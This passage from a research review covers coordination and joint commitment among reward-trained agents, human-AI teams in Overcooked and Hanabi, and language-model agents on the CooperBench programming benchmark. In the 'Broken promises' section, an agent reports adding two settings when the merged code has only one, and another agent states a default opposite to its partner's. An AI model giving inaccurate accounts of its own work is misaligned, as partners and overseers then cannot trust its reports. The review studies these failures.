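Because the researchers had already chosen the goal, the test measured the skills that agreement had helped the agents to learn, not whether they could reach agreement. Agreeing on a goal also didn't settle which agent would go to which landmark. When the same goal was always imposed, each agent went to its favourite of the two landmarks 92 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for agents that had chosen independently. Such habits might fail with a new partner, as they did for the agents with favourite landmarks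 in Matiisen and colleagues' study.

The messages didn't always lead to a shared goal, either. In a version with a smaller reward for individual goals, a leader sometimes signalled that it was heading for one landmark, and the follower adopted a cooperative goal that included it. The follower earned the larger reward by relying on what the leader was going to do anyway. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to hearing that your housemate is buying pasta and deciding to buy the sauce. The leader was still pursuing its own goal, so the follower was using its partner much as the lucky hunters used theirs.

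### Contracts, mediators and burned bridges

Engineers can also leave the agents as they are and change the consequences of letting a partner down. In the stag hunt described earlier, two stag hunters get 4 each, two hare hunters get 1 each, and if they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Suppose both agents sign a binding contract under which an agent that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag must pay the partner 2. If they split up under this contract, the stag hunter gets 2 and the hare hunter gets 1. Hunting stag is then better whatever the partner does, so the risk of hunting it alone is no longer a reason to choose hare.

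But suppose there are two equally good stags, and catching either one takes both hunters. If they go after different stags, both honour the contract and neither owes a penalty, but both go hungry. The contract could name the ridge stag, but then the hunters have to settle on the ridge stag before they sign. If one proposes it and the other accepts, that exchange gets them to converge on one stag, and the penalty only keeps them to the choice.

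The penalty also gives the hunters a different reason to persist than a joint commitment would. If an unusually fat hare worth 7 turns up, a hunter who leaves gets 7 − 2 = 5 instead of 4. A reward maximiser will therefore leave, and its partner will get 2 instead of the expected 4. A joint persistent goal doesn't allow an agent to leave for a better offer, even if it accepts a penalty, and on Gilbert's view the hunter would still need its partner's agreement. A larger penalty would stop the hunter from leaving for this hare, but the hunter would be staying to avoid the penalty.

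A *mediator* is a program that acts on behalf of any agent that hands over control to it. It can toss a coin to choose a target, such as the ridge, and send both hunters there, so they converge every time. But only the mediator needs to store the target, while the hunters just need to expect more reward from handing over control than from acting alone. Traffic lights similarly coordinate drivers who have no goal in common, and Cohen and Levesque use ordinary traffic as an example of coordination without teamwork.

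An agent uses a *commitment device* to remove some of its own options. A hunter might cross a river to the ridge and burn the bridge behind it. A partner who sees this has a strong reason to go to the ridge too. This also produces convergence, but the partner could respond the same way to a landslide that blocked the path to the other stag.

A penalty for leaving adds little when hunters already share their rewards. It is more useful when rewards are individual, and may then help a joint commitment form. Levesque and colleagues observe that suspicion prevents joint commitment, and that international treaties therefore usually depend on verification. A hunter who knows that its partner would lose by leaving has less reason for suspicion, but both hunters must still adopt the goal.

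### Which additions leave a standard agent?

With most of these mechanisms, an agent no longer meets the definition of a standard one, because the mechanisms build in a representation of a joint goal or add a training signal beyond task reward.

| Mechanism | What each agent stores | How the agents agree | What releases them | Still standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM | A named team goal and a record of mutual beliefs | The leader asks and everyone confirms | An announcement that the goal is achieved, impossible or irrelevant | No |
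| Imagined group agent | A joint plan and the history of past rounds | Each makes the same calculation; precedent breaks ties | Signs that the partner is competing | No |
| Bayesian Delegation | Probabilities for who is doing what | Each watches the others' moves | New evidence, or finishing the task | No |
| Learned codes | One of 16 codes | The commander chooses | The commander's next choice | No |
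| Goal-coordination game | One goal per round and a table of messages | The leader signals and the follower interprets | Success or the time limit | Borderline |
| Contract or commitment device | Nothing about a joint goal | By other means, or by following whoever moves first | Payment or expiry, if anything | Yes |
| Mediator | Nothing about a joint goal | The mediator chooses | Taking back control | Yes |

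Contracts, commitment devices and mediators change the situation an agent learns in but leave it a standard reinforcement-learning agent. They therefore don't give it a joint goal, although its network could learn to represent one.

The goal-coordination game is borderline because its agents learn only from their own rewards, but their designers gave them a list of goals, a place to store the current one and a round of messages before they act. With these in place, the agents needed only reward to learn to share most of their cooperative goals. Reward alone hasn't been shown to produce the list or the round of messages, and an agent that chose its goal again at every step might have had less use for either.

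The other additions work alongside reinforcement learning. Bayesian Delegation, for example, uses Q-values to evaluate a cook's moves, so it requires an estimate of how useful each move would be for each task. An engineer could train a standard agent to do the individual tasks well and add a fairly small module for settling which task the team is doing.

Several of the mechanisms let one agent choose the goal. STEAM has a leader, Liu's teams have a commander, and the goal-coordination game picks a leader at random. This is quick and works however many equally good goals there are. But the other agents then depend on a message getting through, which may be why inference-based methods are attractive for working with strangers.

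Fewer of these systems make agents persist with a goal. Only STEAM is designed to make an agent keep a team goal until its teammates know that the goal is finished or hopeless. The agents in the goal-coordination game keep their goal for a whole round, but they have no way to change it. The inference-based methods make agents somewhat slow to change goals, because past moves count as evidence. The learned codes have no built-in mechanism for persistence.

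STEAM also comes closest to obligation, since its pilots must give notice before they stop. Their teammates can ask for a commitment, confirm one and announce that it is over, but they have no message for objecting when somebody breaks it. Tambe had little reason to include such a message, because a pilot that follows the rules never leaves without notice on purpose. A pilot that learned from reward might leave without notice, and its teammates would then need some way to respond.

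## What goes wrong when reward-trained agents work with people?

A person who joins a team of trained agents didn't train with them, so they can't know what habits the agents learned. In the hunting game, people did worse when more of their teammates were Reward Sharing hunters. Most research on why this happens uses the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version of Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and put it in a dish. Both receive 20 points when they serve it.

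### Habits that a newcomer can't know

Suppose a person is cooking with an agent trained by self-play. One soup is ready, and a second pot still needs an onion. The kitchen's layout makes it fastest for the person to fetch the onion while the agent gets a dish and serves the finished soup. But the person is standing next to the dishes and decides to serve the soup herself. The agent has only worked with partners who follow the fastest plan, so it goes for a dish too, and nobody fetches the onion.

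Agents trained by self-play have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft, although they hadn't trained with humans either. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why cooperation is different. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects its partner to help it earn 8 points, but gets 1, the worst possible result, if the partner makes a mistake. Unlike an opponent's mistakes, a partner's mistakes hurt the agent, especially if it was relying on the partner to do something else.

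Cooperation can fail even when the person makes no mistake, because training can produce conventions that work well among the agents but that no outsider would guess. In the card game Hanabi, players give each other hints about their cards, and one group of trained agents came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. A person who reasonably took "red" to be just a hint about color would misunderstand it.

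Carroll and colleagues saw similar habits in the kitchen. In a layout with two pots, the self-play agent used only one and waited there for a soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually relied on everyone going round in one particular direction for each part of the job. If the person came the other way, they collided repeatedly until the person gave way. These agents were persistent but bad at adjusting to a partner, which are separate tests among the four.

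To give an agent some experience of people, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network to imitate the players, then trained a reinforcement-learning agent with this imitator as its partner. They compared this agent with others trained by self-play or in a population of agents.

In a study with 60 people, each playing with one kind of agent, the agent trained with the imitator scored significantly higher overall. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. It also learned both to lead and to follow. When carrying a plate to the pot, it kept to the shorter route, but when carrying onions, it tended to go whichever way the person was going.

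Its advantage was smaller with people than with a simulated person, probably because people learn as they play. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agents always delivered soup by the same route, even when someone was in the way. People noticed this and moved aside. So some of the coordination in these teams came from the people, who had to work out the agent's habits.

The agent trained with the imitator is still a standard reinforcement-learning agent and differs from the self-play agents only in its training partner. This suggests that much of the trouble with self-play agents comes from their unfamiliarity with people rather than from the lack of a joint intention.

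A planning program in the same study also supports this. Its results show that even a joint plan is of little use if the partner doesn't know it or can't keep up with it. Unlike the learned agents, the program planned explicitly for both cooks. At each step, it computed a near-optimal joint plan, carried out the first step of its own part, and planned again. It worked very well with a copy of itself and badly with the simulated person, largely because it expected the partner to move as efficiently as possible and people are much slower.

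### Practising with a wider range of partners

Recording people is expensive, so in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) asked whether agents could learn to work with people by practising with a varied enough set of artificial partners. In their method, *fictitious co-play*, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96 versions.

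The 32 runs settled on different conventions, so the new agent couldn't rely on any one of them. The saved versions differed in skill, so it also had to work with partners who were slow or clumsy. None of these partners learned during the second stage, so the new agent had to do all the adjusting. Its recurrent memory let it keep track of what the current partner had been doing.

Practising with unskilled partners helped a great deal. When Strouse and colleagues left the two less skilled versions out of training, soup deliveries with a simulated person fell from 10.6 to 4.7. With an untrained partner, they fell from 8.6 to 1.0.

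In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup on average, more even than teams whose agent had trained with a model that imitated people. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, people and this agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Some participants noticed that certain partners went round them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

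Later methods vary the practice partners more deliberately. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, *CoMeDi*, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), was the only one of four agents to beat the average score with an expert human partner, which was 3.25. That is a strong result for a partner people had never met, but it comes from one kitchen and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

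Training with varied partners prepares an agent for people who do a task differently, but not for people who want something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent ignores the tomatoes going into the pot and adds onions, producing a mixed soup that is worth nothing. All 96 of its practice partners had been trained to maximise the same reward, so none had a reason to prefer tomatoes. The paper's method, HSP, adds partners with such preferences to the practice set, even when the preferences lower the official score.

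In the onion example, the agent didn't abandon a shared goal, because the two partners had never agreed on tomato soup and the agent hadn't detected that there was a choice of goals to make. The example only resembles a failure of joint intention, in that one partner has a goal and the other doesn't take it up.

### Good scores and unpopular partners

In the card game Hanabi, players don't have to move around, so the challenge is mainly to understand each other. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to play cards in the right order, for a score of up to 25, and they may communicate only by using a turn to give a limited hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards.

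*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that learning agents from different training runs scored barely above zero when paired at Hanabi. Newer training methods have largely solved the problem of pairing agents from separate runs. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested agents trained by *off-belief learning*. The strongest scored 24.2 with its own copy and 23.9 with an agent from a separate run, but it averaged only 13.5 with agents built by unrelated methods.

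Off-belief learning trains agents in levels. The first-level agent learns to play using only what the cards and hints literally reveal, with no assumptions about a partner's habits. The second-level agent is trained on the assumption that its partner plays like the first, and so on. Any conventions therefore start from something a newcomer could work out from the rules.

People's opinions of their partners don't closely follow the score. In a 2021 Hanabi study by Siu and others, people played with a program that followed hand-written rules and with an agent trained by other-play, the method that scrambles arbitrary labels during training. The scores were about the same, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) also reported that people considered rule-based agents better teammates,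 even though learned agents slightly outperformed them. Many of the rule-based programs used human conventions and a simple model of what the other player knew.

The 2025 study was much larger. Each of 241 people played four games with one of eight programs and then four with another, without knowing what kind they were. They rated each program on whether it understood their intentions, whether they worked well as a team, and similar questions. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people don't dislike all learned partners. The other-play agent did poorly again, as did an agent whose training resembled fictitious co-play. People had liked fictitious co-play agents in the cooking game, so a training method that produces popular partners in one game may not do so in another.

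Siu and colleagues then looked for measurements that could predict the ratings. The figures below exclude a program that moved at random, because it would have distorted the results.

| Measurement | Correlation with people's teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely one player's moves relate to the other's | 0.33 |
| Variety of the program's actions | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained copies | 0.23 |
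| Score in the actual games with people | 0.20 |
| Score with the program's own copy | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated programs | 0.05 (not significant) |
| How often it discarded a card it knew was playable | −0.20 |

None of these predicts the ratings well. The comparison also covers only seven programs, which differed in many ways. A program that varied its moves a lot may also have had more understandable conventions, and a correlation across so few programs can't separate their effects.

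Moves that looked irrational annoyed people. Participants could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. When they clicked it after the program played a card, 43 per cent of the clicks were for cards that the program already had enough information to identify as unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often goes with a 9-point drop on the 35-point teamwork scale. But apart from the random program, no program did this in more than 0.5 per cent of its moves, so the estimate extends beyond the behaviour they observed.

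A learned agent may have a good reason for an odd-looking move. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake until it helped win the game. In a cooperative game, though, the partner has to decide what to do next before the reason becomes clear.

### Measuring who relies on whom

A team can also score well when its members barely work together. A capable person can cook most of the soup alone while the agent stays out of the way. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, developed a way to measure how much each player relies on the other's actions.

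They describe each action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and its *effects*, the facts it makes true. Putting an onion on the counter has the effect "onion on counter". Picking it up requires exactly that fact. When one player's action makes true something that the other's later action needs, the two actions form an *interdependence*. It counts as *constructive* if it meets two further conditions:

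1. The object ends up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup that the team serves.
2. The object doesn't go round in a loop. The giver doesn't get it back in the same state, and the receiver didn't already have it in that state earlier.

Two cooks who pass one onion back and forth ten times have no constructive interdependence. They do have it if one cook puts the onion on the counter and the other picks it up and adds it to a soup.

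The study had 36 participants, five of them in a pilot, and tested four methods that train agents with varied partners, including fictitious co-play (FCP) and HSP, the method designed for people with unusual preferences. In one kitchen, the cooks had to cooperate because one had the supplies and the other had the pots. In the other, either cook could make soup alone, but passing onions across a central counter was faster than carrying them round it. Biswas and colleagues also recorded how often the agent failed to use an object that the person had made available.

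| Agent | Points, cooperation optional | Constructive interdependencies | Offers not taken up | Points, cooperation required | Constructive interdependencies | Offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

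Where cooperation was optional, the teams hardly cooperated. The COLE teams served nearly four soups, at 20 points each, with about two useful handovers between teammates. The correlation between a team's score and its constructive interdependencies was only 0.19, so the score was a very weak indicator of how much the players relied on each other.

In the kitchen where cooperation was required, the correlation was 0.81, but this is less informative than it looks because the measure there is close to a count of soups. Every soup needs three onions and a dish, all of which have to cross the counter, and the averages in the table come to about four handovers per soup.

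The figures for offers may also include actions that weren't meant as offers. Biswas and colleagues count any action that could enable the partner's next one, but a person may put an onion down only to free her hands for a dish. Some of the apparent refusals in the human games may therefore not have been refusals.

A test with a scripted partner avoids this problem. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the partner was programmed to put onions on the counter for the agent to use. COLE ignored 89 per cent of these offers and MEP ignored 76 per cent. FCP and HSP ignored them all and earned no points. So agents that had trained with many different partners still failed to recognise a simple, consistent plan. In a preprint of the same work, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) add that the agents seldom started such exchanges themselves.

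One likely cause is that agents rarely come across cooperative strategies during training when they can succeed without them. In a further experiment, Biswas and colleagues added a bonus for each constructive interdependence to the training reward:

training reward = task reward + 0.3 × teaming reward

Agents trained this way made more useful handovers as training went on, while their task reward stayed about the same. The ban on loops prevents an agent from collecting the bonus by passing the same onion back and forth. Agents trained with this bonus are no longer standard reinforcement-learning agents. Biswas and colleagues haven't yet reported how they perform with people.

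A high count also isn't evidence of a joint intention. Factory workers can depend on parts from a supplier they have never heard of. But two cooks who agree to each handle half of the kitchen may have a joint intention with no handovers. The measure works best where passing things would clearly help, as in the scripted test, and where one player keeps trying to pass them.

### What people want from a partner

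If an agent's habits are hard to guess, showing people what it is about to do might help. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, tested this with 60 people playing Overcooked. Half could see the agent's intentions at three levels, from its overall aim down to its next movements, while the other half saw only the kitchen. Each person played 50 rounds of 50 seconds.

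People who could see the intentions trusted the agent more and thought that it contributed more to the team, but they didn't score higher. They also pressed fewer keys. Across the experiment, teams scored more when the person did more and less when the agent did a larger share. Seeing the agent's intentions may therefore have encouraged people to leave more of the work to a partner that wasn't especially good at it. (The agent was a planning program adapted from Carroll and colleagues' planner, not one trained on reward.)

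Displaying an agent's intentions also doesn't commit the agent to them. An agent that replans at every step can show that it is making tomato soup and then switch to onion soup a moment later. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a system with a separate predictor that forecasts the agent's next few moves and shows them as arrows. The arrows could help a person avoid a collision even if the agent had no intentions.

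McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave people control over the agent instead. During training, they added three terms to its reward, for delivering a dish, putting an onion in the pot and putting soup in a dish. They drew a weight for each term at random before every game and showed the weights to the agent, so a single network learned to play in many ways depending on the weights. People could later set each weight to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage".

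The random weights also made the agent a better partner when nobody was controlling it. In a first study with 59 people, the researchers kept all the weights at neutral. The agent scored higher than one trained by ordinary self-play in four of the five kitchens, and people preferred it in the same four.

In the second study, 116 people played with three versions of this agent. One had settings they could choose, one had fixed settings they could see, and one had hidden settings. After allowing for the score, people found the controllable version more effective and more enjoyable than either of the others. Seeing the settings made the agent feel predictable, and choosing them didn't add to that. When people could pick their partner for a final round, most chose the controllable version.

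Participants didn't always use their control over the agent's behaviour to raise their score. In three of the kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think participants may have wanted a partner with one clear job.

People also minded the agent's departures from its settings more when they had chosen those settings themselves. This looks a little like Marta's complaint when José stops walking to the bank, but it could also be the annoyance people feel at a thermostat that doesn't respond to its dial. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing settings that a person imposes with settings that the person and the agent have negotiated. If people were responding to a broken agreement, they should mind departures from the negotiated settings more.

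This preference for control doesn't fit well with the idea that people want an artificial partner with its own commitments. Under a joint commitment, neither party may change the goal alone, but the participants seem to have liked a partner whose goal they could change at the start of each round.

### Helping with a goal and sharing one

Another approach is for the agent to infer what the person wants without asking. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a maze with nine tasks in different places. Either partner can complete a task by reaching it. The agent tries to infer which task the person is heading for so that it can do another.

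The inference resembles the one in the Imagined We model, but it concerns one person's target rather than the team's. Suppose only two tasks are left, one to the person's left and one to the right. In Lin and colleagues' main setting, the simulated person makes the best move for their current task 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. The best move has a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/4 = 0.925, and each of the others 0.025. If both tasks seemed equally likely beforehand, one step to the left makes the odds 37 to 1 that the person is heading for the task on the left (ignoring occasional slips in the maze).

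The agent's policy then receives the full set of probabilities, along with everyone's position and a list of finished tasks. Using all the probabilities is often better than acting only on the most likely goal. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a person wants tomato soup and a 40 per cent chance that she wants onion soup. Adding a tomato is worth 10 if she wants tomato soup and −10 if she doesn't. Fetching a dish is worth 6 either way. An agent that treats its best guess as certain adds the tomato, because 10 is more than 6. An agent that takes both possibilities into account finds that the tomato is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and fetches the dish.

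Lin and colleagues' agent outperformed three simpler ones, but inferring the person's goal contributed very little. The agent's average reward was 775.2 when it inferred the goal, 776.1 when it knew the goal, and 773.4 when it had no information about it. Each step had a penalty of 2, so perfect knowledge of the goal saved just over one step on average. The maze may not have required much coordination. The people were also simulations that behaved as the agent's model assumed, and real people will fit that model less closely.

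*Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers partners whose whole reward function is unknown. The agents first practise with simulated partners that have many different rewards, and learn a policy that takes the partner's reward as an input. When they meet a new partner, they estimate its reward by comparing its behaviour with recorded examples, then feed the estimate into the policy without retraining.

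In one set of StarCraft battles, the partners ranged from cautious ones that valued survival to aggressive ones that valued damage to the enemy. Across 11 kinds of partner, the method earned an average reward of 2.31, compared with 2.07 for the best alternative, an agent that was always aggressive. In a simpler chasing game, some partners changed goals every 20 rounds of testing, and the agents took 5 to 10 of those rounds to adjust. The partners in both games were artificial.

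An *assistance game* is a general framework for this kind of problem. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. A person and a robot both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ (theta) stands for what the person wants, which only the person knows. Because the robot's reward depends on θ, it has a reason to watch the person, ask when it is unsure, and avoid drastic actions until it knows more. The person also has a reason to act in ways that make θ easier to guess.

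The assistant and the person receive the same reward, so in one sense they have the same goal, but the person alone determines what that goal is. If she decides halfway through making tomato soup that she would rather have onion soup, a perfect assistant puts down the tomatoes and fetches onions. If she and a friend had agreed to make tomato soup together, the friend could reasonably object, especially after chopping all the tomatoes. The assistant has no grounds for objecting because it was only trying to find out what she wanted, so there was nothing for them to agree on.

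*Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) applies three features that Bratman finds in cooperative activity to the design of artificial partners: commitment to the joint activity, mutual responsiveness, and commitment to supporting each other. In one example, two flatmates clean their living room together, each responding to what the other does, although one wants a clean home and the other hopes to find a lost earphone.

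In an assistance game, the robot supports the person, but she supports the robot only when doing so raises her own reward. In Lin and colleagues' version, the robot models the person as if she were working alone, so she could receive its help without knowing it was there. Bratman's fourth condition also fails on one side, because the person's goal doesn't depend on the robot's, although the robot's goal lasts as long as hers.

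For many purposes, this is an advantage. Someone who changes her mind about dinner doesn't want to negotiate with the assistant. But she may still need some of what a joint commitment would give her. If the assistant discovers that there are no tomatoes left and quietly stops, she will keep waiting for them, like the helicopter pilots who waited for a scout that had crashed. A good assistant should tell her. STEAM's pilots give this kind of notice because a rule requires it, while an assistant in an assistance game will give it if it predicts that telling her increases her reward.

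### Which of these failures are failures of commitment?

People can have trouble with an artificial partner for at least five reasons, and researchers can test for them in different ways.

| Cause | Example | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar partner | A cook waits at one pot while the person uses the other | The problem shrinks when the agent trains with varied partners |
| Opaque convention | "Red" means that the newest card is playable | The problem shrinks when conventions start from what hints literally reveal |
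| Different goal | The agent adds onions to tomato soup | The problem shrinks when practice partners have different preferences |
| Poor skill | The agent leaves most of the hard work to its partner | The agent also does badly with partners it trained with |
| No joint commitment | The agent leaves the task when something better turns up | The problem remains with a familiar partner, a clear goal and enough skill |

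The Overcooked and Hanabi studies provide good evidence for the first three causes. Poor skill also matters in some cases. Carroll and colleagues found that training hadn't worked well for one position in a two-pot kitchen, and that the resulting agent left most of the hard work to the simulated person.

These games provide almost no evidence about the last cause because, like the hunting game, they don't tempt anyone to leave. An agent that ignores an onion on the counter hasn't broken off a joint activity, since it never joined one. These agents do badly at convergence and adjustment, but it is still unknown whether they would keep to a goal they had settled on with a person.

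Researchers could test this by letting an agent and a person practise until they reliably pass onions to each other. They could then offer the agent a private reward for doing something else, larger than its share of the reward for the soup, and see whether it finishes the soup or at least signals before it leaves. Making the same offer to the human player would show how much people would give up for an artificial partner.

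### From kitchens to workplaces

The best-supported advice for designers is to train agents with partners who vary in convention, skill and preference, and then test the agents with real people. Simulated people are useful for choosing between designs, but they don't adapt as real people do, and the advantage Carroll and colleagues found shrank when they moved from simulated to real people. Designers also have reason to keep agents from making moves that look senseless to a partner, or to explain those moves in advance.

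Evaluators need to measure more than a team's score. Biswas and colleagues show that a team can score well with hardly any cooperation, and Le Guillou and colleagues show that people's trust can rise without any improvement in the score. In the second case, a questionnaire alone would have missed the lack of improvement. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops two questionnaires on how people perceive an artificial partner, using data from 409 people in three studies. Researchers could use these alongside scores and a count of handovers to detect when a partner only seems cooperative.

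It is harder to say how much of this carries over to real work. A round of Overcooked often lasts a minute or less, and the players are strangers who can't talk. In Hanabi, players can give only a few fixed hints. The reward is known in advance and never changes, which Strouse and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their method. Some preferences may also reverse in real work. Siu and colleagues think people liked variety in a Hanabi partner because always making the same move is a terrible strategy in that game, whereas on a production line they might want a partner that does the same thing every time.

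Because the games were short, they probably make unfamiliarity look more important than it would be at work. People began to learn their partner's habits within a few minutes, and colleagues who work together for months have far longer. But over those months, priorities change, other jobs come up, and one partner may finish its part before the other. Problems of commitment should therefore be more common in longer work than in a one-minute soup-making game, where they have hardly any chance to appear.

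## Do language-model agents keep joint commitments?

Unlike the trained hunters and cooks, agents built on language models can tell a partner what they are going to do. In such an agent, a language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Two of these agents can agree on a plan in English and promise each other to do their parts.

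Language-model agents also learn differently from standard reinforcement-learning agents. Developers first train the network to predict human writing, which includes many people making plans, keeping promises and complaining about broken ones, and use reinforcement learning later. *Coopshift* (2026) lists the stages for one model, based on Qwen3-8B. After training on general text, the model learned from example responses. It then went through five rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that people prefer, following explicit instructions, correct mathematics, programs that pass tests, and software repairs that match a reference repair. None of these rewards depends on how well the model works with a partner.

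A language model is not a standard reinforcement-learning agent, because it did not learn from task reward alone. It may have learned something about joint commitment from text, and if it is a poor partner, the reward may not be the cause.

A language-model agent's messages normally stay in the record that it reads before each step. An agent that has written "I'll add the check at line 100" usually still has that sentence in its input twenty steps later, whereas the optimal policy in the restaurant task had no record of where it had been heading. It is not yet clear whether the sentence affects what the agent does.

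### Two features, one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. The study came out in January, then appeared at an ICLR conference workshop in April and, in a later version, at the COLM conference in October.

In each task, two agents each add a feature to the same program. Each agent sees only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy. It can't see its partner's changes, but the two can message each other at any time. When they finish, software merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if both features work.

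The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that they are compatible. But in 77 per cent of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to make conflicting changes. For comparison, a single agent implemented both features. The percentages below come from the published counts of successes.

| Model | One agent alone | Two agents | Share of successes lost |
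|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Different versions of the study put the loss at "around 50%" for the leading models and at 30 per cent on average. In the table, the top three models together lost 48 per cent of their successes, or about 21 percentage points. All five together lost 46 per cent, or 41 per cent after adjusting for task difficulty. The 30 per cent average, from the January abstract, is lower than any of these percentage losses. The October abstract changes it to "at least 30%", which is consistent with the counts.

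Splitting a job between two workers always takes some extra effort, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that agents are bad partners. In the October version, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs using the best models failed about half the time.

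On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 47 per cent with three and 30 per cent with four. Some of this fall is expected, because larger teams have more features that must all work. But if each feature had the same independent chance of working, the two-agent rate would imply about 57 per cent for three agents and 47 per cent for four, which is higher than the observed rates.

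Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, yet succeeded about as often when the researchers removed the message tool. Messages did reduce overlapping edits. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the rest. But two agents can edit different lines and still write code that doesn't work together.

### How one pair failed

One failed task used Jinja, a library for filling in templates. Its "groupby" function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a setting that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same city, which they should by default. Agent 2 had to add a setting that lists the groups in reverse order. Both settings belong in the same short list at the top of the function, so the agents' edits would conflict when merged if they changed the list differently.

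The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about where to make the changes. Agent 1 announced that it would edit lines 1161 to 1230 and told Agent 2 where to put its setting. Agent 2 replied that it would wait for Agent 1 to finish, but waiting could not help because Agent 2 would never see Agent 1's copy.

Agent 2 put both settings into its own copy to avoid a conflict. It then reported that "CA" and "ca" would count as different by default, the opposite of what Agent 1 had written. Neither agent noticed the mismatch. If the merged program uses Agent 2's value, it splits the users from one city into two groups, and Agent 1's feature fails.

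In Bratman's terms, the agents' sub-plans meshed on where to write but not on what to write. The instructions may have encouraged this, since Khatua and colleagues told every agent to prevent merge conflicts and to coordinate "line-by-line", but did not ask the agents to agree on how the finished program should behave. The researchers had already revised the instructions several times with only marginal improvements, but many of those revisions were also about avoiding conflicts.

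### Broken promises

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs. They attributed 42 per cent of the failures to wrong expectations, where one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work weren't happening. They attributed another 26 per cent to breakdowns in communication, such as when one agent asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

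The remaining 32 per cent were failures of commitment. In one case, an agent promised to add two settings to a program and later reported that it had added both. The merged program had only one, and it crashed when the tests used the other.

This category includes promises that the partner had no way to check, as well as broken promises. None of the published examples shows an agent dropping its part because something better came up. José stops on the way to the bank because he has decided to go home, whereas the agent with the missing setting is more like someone who mistakenly tells you he posted your letter. If the agent believed that it had finished, it met the terms of Levesque and colleagues' joint persistent goal, which requires partners to report what they believe, even though its partner was left with a program that crashed.

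Khatua and colleagues suspect that training makes it hard for agents to rely on each other. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, because users may try to mislead them. When a partner reports adding code at line 50, the agent can only check its own copy of the code, where line 50 hasn't changed. This would explain why agents ignore what their partners tell them, but the researchers haven't tested this explanation.

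Some pairs coordinated well, though rarely. They explicitly confirmed who would do what, assigned exact ranges of lines, or settled a disagreement by choosing between fully specified options. Unlike STEAM's pilots, they did this without being told to.

### Newer models and shared notes

CooperBench (2026), a report by the project's own researchers, gives May 2026 results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, on almost all of the tasks.

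| How the agents worked | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Two equal partners who could fetch each other's code | 51% |
| One agent alone | 56% |
| A lead and a member with a task list, shared notes and reporting rules | 61% |
| The same team without the reporting rules | 62% |

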